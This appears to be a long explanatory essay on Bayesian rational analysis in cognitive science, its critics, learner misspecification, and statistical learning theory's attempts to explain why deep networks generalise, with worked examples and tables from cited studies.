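Expected utility depends on the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities, and experiments that fit only utilities don't test those probabilities. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stated probabilities fit its decisions, without assuming any particular utility function. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate conversation, what to do about the same patient. If a model gives several patients a 30 per cent chance of being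 ill, that stated belief gives it no reason to treat some and not others, however it weighs the drawbacks of treatment. If the patients it treats nevertheless turn out to be ill more often than those it leaves untreated, its decisions contain information that its stated probability left out.

Yamin and colleagues found such discrepancies in four medical settings, although they were small in the strongest models. Their test requires that utility depend only on the action and the patient's true condition, not on the description of the case. Without that restriction, some utility function would fit any pattern of decisions, as happens with utilities over whole histories, and the test could never show that the stated probabilities were wrong.

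## Deriving thought from optimal inference

An agent that satisfies Savage's axioms has a probability for every event on its list, but the axioms don't determine what those probabilities are or how well they match the world. Since about 1990, many cognitive scientists have assumed that people draw close to the best possible conclusions from what they have seen, and have used this assumption to derive theories of memory, word learning, vision and everyday guesswork. Critics reply that the method is flexible enough to make almost any behaviour look optimal.

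### Bayes' rule and rational analysis

Bayes' rule specifies how the probability of a hypothesis H should change when some evidence E comes in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before seeing the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, how probable the evidence would be if H were true. Dividing by P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, makes the new probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to 1. The result, P(H | E), is the posterior.

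*Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (Bowers and Davis, 2012) gives the example of a blood test for lung cancer. Suppose 0.5 per cent of 30-year-old men have the disease, and the test detects 99.5 per cent of cancers but is also positive for 1 per cent of healthy men. Among 1,000 men, about five have cancer and nearly all of those test positive, but so do about ten of the healthy ones. A positive result therefore means a one-in-three chance of cancer. If a third of 90-year-old lifelong smokers have the disease, the same result for one of them means a 98 per cent chance. Doctors often get this wrong. In one survey that Bowers and Davis cite, 95 out of 100 gave roughly the test's detection rate as the answer, as though the prior probability of cancer made no difference.

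In *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990), the psychologist John Anderson proposed rational analysis, a general method for deriving behaviour from principles like this one. The researcher first states the goal of a mental process and mathematically models the environment to which the process is adapted. The researcher then makes as few assumptions as possible about the limits on computation, derives the best behaviour under these conditions, and compares it with experimental results. If the two disagree, the researcher revises the assumptions and repeats the procedure.

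In Anderson's theory of memory, the goal is to find the fact that a person needs in the present situation. People need some facts more often than others, and are more likely to need a fact that they used recently. The theory's only assumption about computation is that memories come up one at a time and that checking each one uses resources. If a memory has probability p of being the right one, finding the right one is worth G, and each check uses resources worth C, then the best policy is to check memories from highest p to lowest and stop when p × G falls below C. Facts that a person uses often should therefore come to mind fastest, and a fact unused for years should seem forgotten even if the brain still stores it.

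These predictions come from how p changes with time, which researchers can measure outside the laboratory. Anderson and Lael Schooler measured it in *New York Times* headlines, assuming that each word in a headline requires the reader to recall what it refers to. According to the entry on rational analysis in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the statistics of these demands on memory resembled those in the theory. Anderson and his colleagues later changed the theory in response to data from Twitter messages and Reddit comments. Most rational analyses lack such hard evidence about the environments they assume, according to the same entry.

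### Predicting films, poems and pharaohs

In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) chose questions about quantities whose real-world distributions they could look up. If a film has taken $40 million so far, how much will it take in total? If a man is 60, to what age will he live? In each case the subject knows the value so far, t, and has to predict the total, T.

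The model's prior is the actual distribution of totals, which Griffiths and Tenenbaum took from public records such as the takings of 5,302 films and the lengths of 1,000 poems. The likelihood assumes that one could come across the film or the man at any point from 0 to T with equal probability, so each value of t in that range has probability 1/T. The model then predicts the median of the posterior, the value that the true total is equally likely to be above or below.

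The best prediction then depends on the shape of the prior. Film takings roughly follow a power law, in which most films earn little and a few earn a great deal, so the prior is proportional to T^(−γ) for some constant γ. Multiplying by the likelihood and adding up the tail gives a probability of (t/x)^γ that the total exceeds x. This equals one half when x = 2^(1/γ) × t, so the best guess is a fixed multiple of the takings so far. For films the multiple is about 1.5, which turns $40 million into $60 million. The same rule fails badly for life spans, because it would predict that a 75-year-old will live to about 112.

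| Quantity | Shape of the prior | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Life spans, film running times | Bell curve | Near the average for a low t, slightly above t for a high one |
| Film takings, poem lengths | Power law | t times a constant |
| Terms in Congress, pharaohs' reigns | Rises, then falls off exponentially | t plus a constant |

Two groups of undergraduates, 208 and 142 people, answered one question on each of five topics. Each question contained one of five values of t. For life spans, film running times, film takings, the lengths of poems and terms in Congress, Griffiths and Tenenbaum described the median answers as indistinguishable from the model's predictions, although they had tuned no parameter to the answers. Participants' predictions of cake baking times were also close to the model's, even though these times are irregularly distributed. Griffiths and Tenenbaum left out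 a question about marriages because 52 per cent of participants answered that the marriage would last for ever.

These results rule out some simple alternatives. Always doubling t is the best policy for someone who knows nothing about the quantity, but it would have worked badly on most of the questions. Ignoring priors, as the doctors did with the blood test, would also have worked badly.

The students overestimated the reigns of pharaohs. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 other students how long a pharaoh typically ruled, and the median answer was 30 years, about twice the true figure. Given how long a pharaoh has already ruled, Bayes' rule predicts another 6.5 years using the true distribution and another 12.4 using the second group's estimate. The 12.4-year figure closely fitted the first group's predictions, which suggests that they reasoned well from a false belief about how long pharaohs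 ruled.

Nobody knew the true distribution of time spent on hold on the telephone, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum inferred the prior from people's answers. A power law with γ = 2.43 fitted best, which amounts to predicting a total wait of 1.33 times the wait so far. This question is a much weaker test than the others because the researchers chose the prior to fit the data they were explaining.

The design also cannot show any individual's prediction curve, because each student saw only one value of t per topic. Each point on the curves is a median over some 25 to 40 people. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) showed in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?* that the group could be this accurate even if each member remembered only two examples of the quantity and applied a simple rule of thumb. The original study is good evidence that people's experience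 of films and life spans is representative, but weaker evidence that any one person knows the whole distribution.

### Choices made after the fact

Marcus and Davis (2013) returned to the poem question, in which a friend reads out her favourite line and says it is, for example, line 12. The model assumes that favourite lines are spread evenly through poems. Marcus and Davis checked this against a collection of favourite passages on the Academy of American Poets website and found that the passages cluster at the beginnings and ends. They then calculated the best predictions from this collection and compared them with the original model's predictions and the students' answers. They counted only the lines after the quoted one, because everyone knows the poem has at least 12 lines.

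| Number of the line quoted | 2 | 5 | 12 | 32 | 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further lines, students' answers | 8 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 28 |
| Further lines, original model | 9 | 9 | 4 | 11 | 19 |
| Further lines, model with recorded favourites | 10 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The answers follow the original model loosely and the corrected one hardly at all from line 12 onwards. The study of films has a similar problem, because films earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* took $158 million in its first three days, so hardly anyone can have heard its running total when it stood at $10 million. A model that allowed for this would predict lower totals, and the students' guesses would be too high by comparison.

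Marcus and Davis also made some debatable choices. The favourite passages had a median length of four lines, so they had to assume that the friend picks one line of the passage at random. A student could reasonably have ignored the word "favourite" and thought only about how long poems are. Still, the word "optimal" in the study's title depends on the assumption about where favourite lines fall, and nobody had checked that assumption before publication.

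The rule that turns beliefs into actions can matter just as much. In an experiment by Michael Frank and Noah Goodman, people saw a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. They learned that a speaker had called one "blue", and divided $100 into bets on which one the speaker meant. Frank and Goodman assumed that speakers choose words in proportion to how specific they are. "Circle" fits one object and "blue" fits two, so a speaker who means the blue circle would say "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third. Adjusted for how noticeable each object is, their model predicts bets of $43 on the blue square and $57 on the blue circle, which is close to what people bet.

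According to decision theory, however, the speaker should always use the more specific word, so "blue" can only mean the square and the listener should bet all $100 on it. A listener who follows decision theory but expects the speaker to choose words in proportion to how specific they are should bet all $100 on the circle. In their supplement, Marcus and Davis also gave the speaker one extra word, "round", and left the original model otherwise unchanged. The square then became the favourite, at $55 to $45.

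Goodman, Frank and colleagues defended the models in *Relevant and Robust* (2015) but didn't persuade Marcus and Davis. The proportional rule has independent support, since psychologists had used such rules for decades to describe how people choose. But because the rule describes people's habits, a model that needs it can't show that people act as decision theory recommends.

Researchers also choose which tasks to report. One successful model of how people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall assumes that they apply Newton's laws to a slightly blurred picture of the blocks. Marcus and Davis applied this model to a balance beam with a weight of 3 at distance 3 on the left and a weight of 4 at distance 2 on the right. The left side goes down, because 3 × 3 is more than 4 × 2. The model predicts that people will get this right unless the blur is implausibly large, but children and many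 adults look only at the weights and get it wrong. If researchers mostly report tasks like the tower, the theory will look more general than it is.

Bowers and Davis documented changes to priors and utilities. Slow objects appear even slower at low contrast. A Bayesian model from 2002 explained this by a prior belief that most things move slowly, which has more influence when the evidence is poor. The model's creators acknowledged having no direct evidence for the prior. Other experiments found that fast objects can appear faster at low contrast. Two defenders of the approach answered that a prior that rises again at high speeds would fit such data.

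A study of penalty kicks did something similar with utilities. Goalkeepers usually jump before the kick, although they would save more goals by waiting. The study concluded that jumping is optimal, because conceding a goal feels worse to a goalkeeper who stood still. That may be true, but if goalkeepers had waited, the study could have concluded that waiting was optimal, using a simpler utility function.

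In the same period, Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2011) attacked what they called Bayesian Fundamentalism, the attempt to explain behaviour by rational analysis without studying mental mechanisms. Chater, Goodman and colleagues (2011), in *The imaginary fundamentalists*, answered that no such school exists, and that Bayesian researchers study algorithms and the brain and rigorously compare competing models. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians got their beliefs*, described the framework as a way of generating hypotheses that makes no general claim that people are optimal. They counted the 2006 study of predictions among the rare studies that do claim optimality, and agreed with Bowers and Davis that such a claim requires strong constraints on the model.

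The dispute was partly about what Bayesian researchers had meant. Frank (2013) says that attitudes to optimality differ a good deal within the field and have changed as researchers turned to mental processes. This account fits the record better than either side's. Bowers and Davis object in their rejoinder that any Bayesian analysis must begin by assuming that people are nearly optimal. This is true when the researcher derives the prior from the environment, since only near-optimality connects the environment to the behaviour, but not when the researcher estimates the prior from people's answers. In that case, the model is one description of behaviour among others, and it has to predict better than simpler ones.

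### Estimated priors and computing costs

Tauber, Navarro, Perfors and Steyvers (2017), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition Revisited*, took this second route deliberately. They distinguish an optimal Bayesian model, used as a standard to compare people with, from a descriptive one, used to claim only that people combine some prior with some likelihood. In the descriptive version, the researcher finds the prior that makes the observed judgements most probable, as one would fit a learning rate, and then compares the resulting model with its rivals. The fitted prior is an estimate of what people believe, whether or not their beliefs are accurate.

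This replaces the problem of justifying the prior with one of identifiability. In the waiting-time question, multiplying the elapsed wait by 1.33 implies γ = 2.43 if people think they are equally likely to be asked at any moment of a wait. If they instead think the probability of being asked rises in proportion to the time elapsed, the likelihood is 2t/T² rather than 1/T, and a prior with γ = 1.43 leads to exactly the same answers. No number of further answers to this question could distinguish the two combinations of prior and likelihood, so the researcher would have to ask people directly about typical waits, as Griffiths and Tenenbaum did for the pharaohs.

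Another group kept optimality but changed the problem. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon had proposed replacing the perfect rationality assumed in economics with a kind suited to "cognitively limited agents", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* puts it. In 2020 Falk Lieder and Griffiths set out their version of this idea, resource-rational analysis. It replaces rational analysis's search for the best behaviour with a search for the best algorithm, the one with the highest expected utility after a deduction for the computation it uses.

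Suppose a person estimates the length of a film by recalling n examples and averaging them. If the lengths have variance 100 and the person's loss is the squared error, random variation in which examples come to mind adds 100/n to the expected loss. If the effort of recalling each example counts as a further loss of c, the total is 100/n + cn, which is smallest at n = √(100/c). The best number of examples is ten when c = 1 and two when c = 25. Someone who uses only two examples, as Mozer, Pashler and Homaei suggested people do, might therefore be making the best use of a memory that takes a lot of effort to search.

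By the same arithmetic, any number of examples is optimal for some value of c, so a researcher who fits c to behaviour gains another adjustable quantity of the kind Bowers and Davis objected to. Measuring c separately avoids this problem. Cvetomir Dimov and colleagues (2024) took this approach with a fast-paced video game. They measured the precision of each person's movements in simple tasks, derived the best way to play for someone with that precision, and predicted differences in how people played.

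### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Every Bayesian model, optimal or descriptive, starts from a list of hypotheses, and its learner, like Savage's agent, cannot discover that the list is incomplete. If the true hypothesis is not on the list, the learner is misspecified. As evidence accumulates, a misspecified learner usually becomes extremely confident in one of its hypotheses, even though the evidence counts against all of them.

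Suppose a learner thinks that a coin lands heads either 20 or 60 per cent of the time, and gives each possibility a probability of one half. The coin is actually fair, and in 100 flips it lands heads 50 times. The odds in favour of 60 per cent are now

(0.6^50 × 0.4^50) / (0.2^50 × 0.8^50) = (0.24 / 0.16)^50 = 1.5^50,

or about 640 million to one. The learner is practically certain of something false, and would pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads and is worth 50 cents. More flips make it more certain.

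The statistician Robert Berk proved the general result in 1966. If the observations are independent draws from a fixed process, then under some technical conditions the posterior concentrates on whichever hypotheses are closest to the true process. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how much lower the log-probability of the data is, on average per observation, under the hypothesis than under the true process. For the fair coin it is 0.0204 for the 60 per cent hypothesis and 0.2231 for the 20 per cent hypothesis. Over 100 flips, the difference of 0.2027 adds up to 20.27, and e^20.27 is again about 640 million.

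The hypothesis closest to the truth in this sense can lead to a worse decision than one further away. Suppose a machine fails on 10 per cent of its runs, and a learner considers only failure rates of 1 and 25 per cent. One per cent is numerically nearer to the truth, but it makes each failure so improbable that after ten failures in 100 runs the odds favour 25 per cent by about 1,300 to one. If replacing the machine is worthwhile only when the rate is above 20 per cent, the learner will replace it needlessly, whereas it would have kept the machine if it had believed the rate was 1 per cent.

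Two hypotheses can also be equally close to the truth, as when a learner must choose between 40 and 60 per cent as the chance that a fair coin lands heads. Its odds in favour of 60 per cent are 1.5 to the power of heads minus tails. That difference is typically about 10 in either direction after 100 flips and about 100 after 10,000, so the learner spends most of its time nearly certain of one hypothesis and occasionally becomes nearly certain of the other.

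A small prior probability on the truth is enough to prevent all this. If the first learner had given the fair coin a probability of one in a million, and split the rest equally between its two hypotheses, then 500 heads in 1,000 flips would have left it favouring the fair coin over the 60 per cent hypothesis by about 1,500 to one. The idealised agent AIXI relies on this effect, with a prior that covers every computable environment. A learner with a short list can protect itself only by checking its predictions against the data. The 60 per cent hypothesis predicts about 600 heads in 1,000 flips, and 500 is more than six standard deviations below that. Bayes' rule does not include this check, which is one reason misspecification is dangerous for machines that infer people's goals from a fixed list of possibilities.

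### Training a network on a Bayesian model and then on people

Psychologists who build Bayesian models face the same difficulty, because the hypotheses they give their imaginary learner may not include the ones people use. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026) proposes starting from such a model and using human data to correct it.

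The method has two stages. In the first, a computer repeatedly draws a hypothesis from the Bayesian model's prior and generates examples from it. A neural network with about 30 million adjustable parameters learns to predict the next label from the preceding examples. After at least 100,000 of these artificial problems, the network gives nearly the same answers as the Bayesian model, without adding up the probabilities of all the hypotheses. In the second stage, the researchers train the network further on people's answers and keep the version that best predicts a separate set of answers. This training can move the network away from the prior, the likelihood or Bayes' rule itself wherever the answers support it.

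Lake and colleagues tried this on four tasks. In the number game, people see a few numbers from an unknown program and judge which others it would produce. In the second task, they learn which objects are "wudsy" under rules such as "the largest blue object in the set". The third is a classic experiment by Roger Shepard and colleagues on sorting objects by shape, colour and size. In the fourth, people work out an invented language whose words stand for sequences of colours. The table gives the logarithm of the probability that each model assigned to held-out human answers. Numbers closer to zero are better, and a gain of one point means the answers were 2.7 times as probable under the model.

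| Model | Number game | Logical rules | Shepard's categories | Invented language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | −31,333 | −79,023 | −5,554 | not computed |
| Network, first stage only | −31,436 | −77,250 | −5,601 | −466 |
| Network, human data only | −31,465 | −106,926 | −5,925 | −1,654 |
| Network, both stages | −28,158 | −69,424 | −5,261 | −344 |

Both stages were necessary. The network that skipped the Bayesian stage came last every time, because the human datasets were small. For the invented language, for example, the researchers could train on answers from only 166 people.

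In the number game, after seeing 66 and 78, the Bayesian model gives "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53 and "even numbers" only 0.05, but people mostly overlooked the multiples of 6. The model gives the narrower rule more weight because it assumes that the program picks at random from the numbers its rule allows. Up to 100 there are 16 multiples of 6 and 50 even numbers, so the two examples are about ten times as probable under "multiples of 6" (50/16 squared). The trained network's answers were consistent with a weight of 0.46 on "even numbers", and its predictions correlated with people's at 0.81 across the held-out sets, against 0.66 for the Bayesian model.

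Lake and colleagues also checked whether adjusting the Bayesian model would have been enough. Estimating a separate prior for each of its 5,084 hypotheses from the human data slightly lowered the score on held-out answers, to −31,419. When they let the likelihoods vary freely as well, the score rose to −28,737, an improvement about four-fifths as large as the network's. In this task, the main error was the assumption about how the program picks its examples, which a researcher who estimated only the prior would have missed.

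The gain on logical rules was measured mostly on rules for which the network had already seen human data, though it also improved on the 11 rules that were new to it. In Shepard's task the network was too accurate, getting 87 per cent right when simulating younger adults, who got 79 per cent. A network trained on data from one laboratory's version of that task predicted another laboratory's participants almost as well as a network trained on the second laboratory's own data. In the invented language the network learned people's habit of translating each word into one colour, but applied it too often. The habit accounted for 44 per cent of the network's errors and 24 per cent of people's.

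In the first three tasks the human data moved the network towards simpler rules than the Bayesian model favoured. Lake and colleagues measured this by approximating the network's answers with a weighted mixture of the Bayesian model's own hypotheses. If people use a rule that is not among those hypotheses, this analysis can describe it only as a mixture of them.

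## Deriving what learners can do from assumptions about data

In Lake and colleagues' experiments, the network that learned only from people's answers came last on every task because it had too few answers to learn from. Statistical learning theory studies how many examples are enough. Its basic results depend only on an assumption about where the examples come from and a list of the rules the learner might end up with, so we can use them without knowing how the learner works or what it believes. Neural networks learn well from far fewer examples than these results require, and theorists still disagree about why.

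### A guarantee for a fixed list of rules

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) illustrates the theory with a shopper at a market in Groningen who wants to predict from a mango's colour and softness whether it is good. The shopper has already tasted some mangoes. A learning algorithm takes these labelled examples and returns a rule, called a hypothesis or classifier, for judging all future mangoes.

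The theory assumes that past and future mangoes are independent draws from the same distribution, which the shopper does not need to know anything about. It also assumes that the rule comes from a class H fixed before the shopper looks at the data. The simplest guarantee further requires that some rule in H is never wrong.

Suppose the rules all have the form "good if the colour lies between these two limits and the softness between those two", and each limit can take 32 values. There are then 32^4 = 2^20 combinations, or about a million. The shopper picks any rule that fits every mango tasted so far, and the danger is that a bad rule fits them by luck. Call a rule bad if it is wrong about more than a fraction ε of all mangoes. It judges one random mango correctly with a probability below 1 − ε, and m in a row with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Since H contains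 at most |H| bad rules, the probability that any of them fits all m examples is below |H| × e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the sum is 13.9 + 4.6 = 18.5, and dividing by 0.05 gives about 370. After 370 mangoes, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that every rule that still fits misjudges at most one mango in twenty. This holds for any distribution of mangoes and any way of choosing among the rules that fit. Doubling the number of rules raises the number of mangoes needed by only about 14.

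If no rule in H is perfect, so that the learner is misspecified, a similar argument gives a weaker guarantee. With about 3,800 mangoes, there is a 99 per cent chance that every rule's error rate on the sample is within five percentage points of its true error rate. Theorists call this uniform convergence because it holds for all the rules at once. A shopper who picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on the sample will then do nearly as well as the best rule in H, though even the best rule may be poor.

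Independence is a hard assumption for an agent to meet, because its actions affect what it sees. A shopper who gives up on green mangoes after two bad ones no longer has a random sample. In a bandit task with drifting rewards, the distribution itself changes from trial to trial. This guarantee doesn't cover such cases, though theorists have other results for some of them.

Counting the rules in a class also fails when the class is infinite, such as all the straight lines one could draw across a chart of colour against softness. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis replaced the count with a measure of how flexibly a class can fit data. The VC dimension, named after them, is the largest number of points that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane it is three. Uniform convergence holds for every distribution if and only if the VC dimension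 is finite, and a smaller VC dimension gives a stronger guarantee. The VC dimension can differ greatly from the number of adjustable parameters, since sine waves with a single adjustable frequency have an infinite VC dimension, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out.

For a neural network, counting the possible parameter settings gives a bound too weak to be useful. If a computer stores each parameter in 32 bits, a network with a million parameters has at most 2^32,000,000 possible settings. The logarithm of that number is about 22 million, so the formula requires about 440 million examples at the same ε and δ. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, has 50,000 training images. With that many examples, the formula guarantees only that the error rate is below 444, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Yet networks of this size classify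 new CIFAR-10 photographs well. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a number of examples that is enough for any distribution, while a particular problem may need fewer, but the theorem does not explain why the networks succeed.

### No free lunch

A learner that can represent every possible rule needs some reason to prefer one to another, since many of them fit the data equally well. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 makes this precise. Suppose mangoes differ in three yes-or-no features, which gives eight kinds, and the shopper has tasted five of them. There are eight ways to label the other three kinds good or bad. Whatever a learner predicts, it gets all three right under one labelling, two right under three, one right under three, and none right under the last. The average is 1.5 right out of 3, even for a learner that predicts the opposite of whatever the examples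 suggest.

The theorem depends on giving every labelling equal weight. In Bayesian terms, this is a prior under which a separate coin flip decides whether each kind of mango is good or bad, so tasting one kind provides no information about the others. Nearly all labellings of a large set have no pattern, and a learner that expects patterns does badly on most of them. That matters little if the problems the learner faces have patterns.

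The theorem therefore shows that a learner must favour some patterns over others. It doesn't show that each kind of real problem needs its own learner, although many researchers drew that conclusion. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) notes that researchers have instead moved from separate designs for images, text and tables to one design, the transformer, for nearly everything. A partial explanation is that different kinds of real data have a lot in common. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) give the example of word frequencies, which follow a similar power law in many languages, and mention that images and sounds share statistical regularities too.

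### Networks that memorise random labels

The classical explanation could still hold if training reached only a small, simple subset of a network's possible settings, leaving much of its flexibility unused. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the label of every CIFAR-10 training image with one of the ten categories picked at random, which left no relationship between image and label to learn, and trained the networks exactly as before.

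| Network | Parameters | New images, true labels | Training images, random labels | New images, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The percentages are the share of images each network classified correctly. All four networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new images. An Inception network also memorised 95 per cent of about a million random labels on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories. So training can reach settings that fit pure noise, and a small, simple subset of the possible settings would not contain these.

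The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's error on its training data and its error on new data. For Inception it was about 14 percentage points with the true labels and 90 with random labels. The network and training procedure were the same both times, so neither can explain the difference by itself. This rules out explanations based on VC dimension or on how little the training algorithm's output changes when one example is replaced, since the usual form of the latter measure does not depend on the labels.

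Another candidate was regularisation, the use of techniques that discourage complicated solutions. Zhang and colleagues retrained Inception without the two they had used, random cropping of the images and shrinking of the weights, and its accuracy on new images fell only from 89 to 86 per cent. They also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, that is 103,072 parameters, less than a tenth as many as the smallest network in the table has.

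### Tests of newer bounds and measures

Many theorists responded with bounds that depend on the size of a network's trained weights, or on how far the weights have moved from their starting values, rather than on their number. They hoped that networks with small weights would form a simple enough class. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested whether such bounds shrink with more data, as networks' errors do. They trained five-layer networks on different numbers of handwritten digits. The error on new digits fell in proportion to m^(−0.43), where m is the number of training examples, but two leading bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. With ten times the data, the error fell by a factor of about 2.7, while the bounds became almost five times larger. The bounds grew because the weights became larger and moved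 further from their starting values as the training set grew. The bounds behaved better when the networks processed more examples at each training step.

Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that, in some settings, no refinement of this kind can work. They considered only the classifiers that training would actually produce, and assumed that each is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples. Uniform convergence is useful only if, on a typical sample, every classifier in this set has an error rate close to its error rate on new examples. In their settings, for almost every sample, some classifier in the set gets nearly all of the sample wrong, even though it gets almost all new examples right. The best error rate that uniform convergence can guarantee is therefore 1 − ε or worse.

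The proof covers a linear classifier and two kinds of very wide network, trained without explicit regularisation on artificial data. One referee for NeurIPS 2019, which published the paper, did not think the claim in the title was correct, but the conference gave Nagarajan and Kolter an award for new directions. The "may" in the title seems about right, since the result shows that uniform convergence can fail for learners that generalise well, but not that it fails for the networks people use.

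In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared 40 complexity measures on the same networks. Most earlier papers that proposed a measure had tested it on only a few networks. Jiang and colleagues took three values for each of seven design choices, such as depth, width and learning rate, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 3^7 = 2,187 combinations. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total above 10,000. They then scored each measure on how well it ranked the networks by generalisation gap, where 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

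| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Bound from the weights' spectral norms | −0.54 |
| VC dimension | −0.25 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 |
| Path norm, another measure of weight size | 0.37 |
| Sharpness, adjusted for the size of each weight | 0.48 |

The spectral bound is a proven theorem, but it put about 77 per cent of pairs of networks in the wrong order. This is possible because a true upper limit can be so far above the real values that it orders them badly. The best measure was sharpness, which ordered about 74 per cent of pairs correctly. It measures how small a change to the weights is enough to make the network start making mistakes on its training data.

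Some of the positive scores are less impressive than they look. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that tracked only a network's depth, and otherwise guessed, would score 0.36. So they also averaged the scores over groups of networks that differed in only one design choice. The depth-only measure's score fell to 0.11 and the adjusted sharpness measure's rose to 0.52. All the networks were image classifiers of one general design, so the ranking of measures may not hold for language models.

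### The alchemy dispute

The lack of a theory had already caused a public quarrel. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at the same conference for a paper he had written ten years earlier with Benjamin Recht, one of Zhang's co-authors. In his speech he said that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists had made real discoveries, he noted, in fields such as metallurgy and glassmaking, but they had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He thought alchemy was good enough for sharing photographs, but not for systems that are used in health care or that shape public debate. He complained that researchers were adopting techniques nobody could explain, and that small changes in software could ruin a training run without anyone knowing why. He wanted researchers to run more simple experiments and prove more simple theorems.

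Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research, replied online that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers had built telescopes before there was a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also thought that demanding theory first had done harm. In his account, researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because the networks lacked guarantees, despite plenty of evidence that they worked.

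LeCun's examples are a good argument for using a method before anyone can explain it, which Rahimi had not ruled out. They are a weaker response to Rahimi's worry about safety, because early steam engines often exploded. More than eight years later, Simon and colleagues still describe the training and use of large models as "more alchemy than science".

### Whether the existing theory was enough

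Lecturers at the University of Washington (2025) were still teaching that generalisation bounds are rarely below 1 when one plugs in real values. Wilson argues that this reputation comes from looking at the wrong bounds, and that a suitable theory has existed for decades. In the version that he favours, the theorist gives each possible network h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every network then satisfies

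error on new data ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where n is the number of training examples. The proof resembles the one for mangoes, except that it divides the permitted chance of failure, δ, in proportion to the weights. If all the weights are equal, ln(1/P(h)) is just ln|H|, and the bound is useless for a large network. Wilson instead gives more weight to networks with short descriptions. If a trained network's file can be compressed to C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is roughly C × ln 2.

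Suppose a million-parameter network makes no mistakes on the 50,000 training images and compresses to 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. With δ = 0.01, its error rate on new images is at most about 24 per cent. If it can't be compressed at all, the limit is about 1,490 per cent. The random labels take log2(10) = 3.3 bits each to record, so a network that has memorised all 50,000 will generally need at least 166,000 bits. The limit is then 107 per cent, which guarantees nothing. This is the right result, because the network can only guess the labels of new images. Using a bound of this general type, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues showed in 2022 that a network with millions of parameters had an error rate of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, with 95 per cent probability.

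Wilson also shows that much simpler models behave in the same supposedly mysterious way. One is a curve that can include powers of x up to the 150th, with a larger penalty on higher powers. It fits simple data with a simple curve, and fits pure noise by bending through every point. Linear models can also show double descent, in which the error on new data falls as a model grows, rises around the size at which the model can just fit all its training data, and then falls again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues made double descent famous in 2019, but Wilson traces it to work by physicists in 1989.

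This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that deep learning contradicts statistics, but it is less clear whether it explains why networks generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to accounts in which networks generalise because training tends to find simple solutions. Classical theorems are about classes of rules, and they hold for a small class even if every rule in it is complicated. The newer accounts are about the simplicity of a single trained network, which depends on how the network is described. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects this kind of simplicity to generalisation, and think that the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like ordinary good method.

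Wilson's bound is a theorem about single networks, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because it holds for any weights fixed in advance. A theorist who gave most of the weight to a few long and intricate networks would get an equally good guarantee for those. Wilson answers the point about descriptions by arguing that switching programming languages changes the length of a description by kilobytes at most, which is negligible next to terabytes of data. This works for large datasets, but with CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, one extra kilobyte would raise the limit in the example from 24 to 33 per cent.

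The bound is useful only if training tends to produce compressible networks. That depends on the networks and the data, and the theorem does not prove it. Wilson cites some evidence for it from experiments in which Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues drew parameter settings at random until one fitted the training data. The resulting networks did about as well on new data as networks trained in the usual way, which suggests that settings that generalise greatly outnumber those that only memorise. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks appear to favour compressible solutions more strongly.

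The bound also cannot be used to predict anything in advance, since one has to train the network before compressing it. Someone who only wants to know the error rate can measure it on held-out data. By the same reasoning, with 10,000 test images there is a 99 per cent probability that the true error rate is at most 1.5 percentage points above the measured one.

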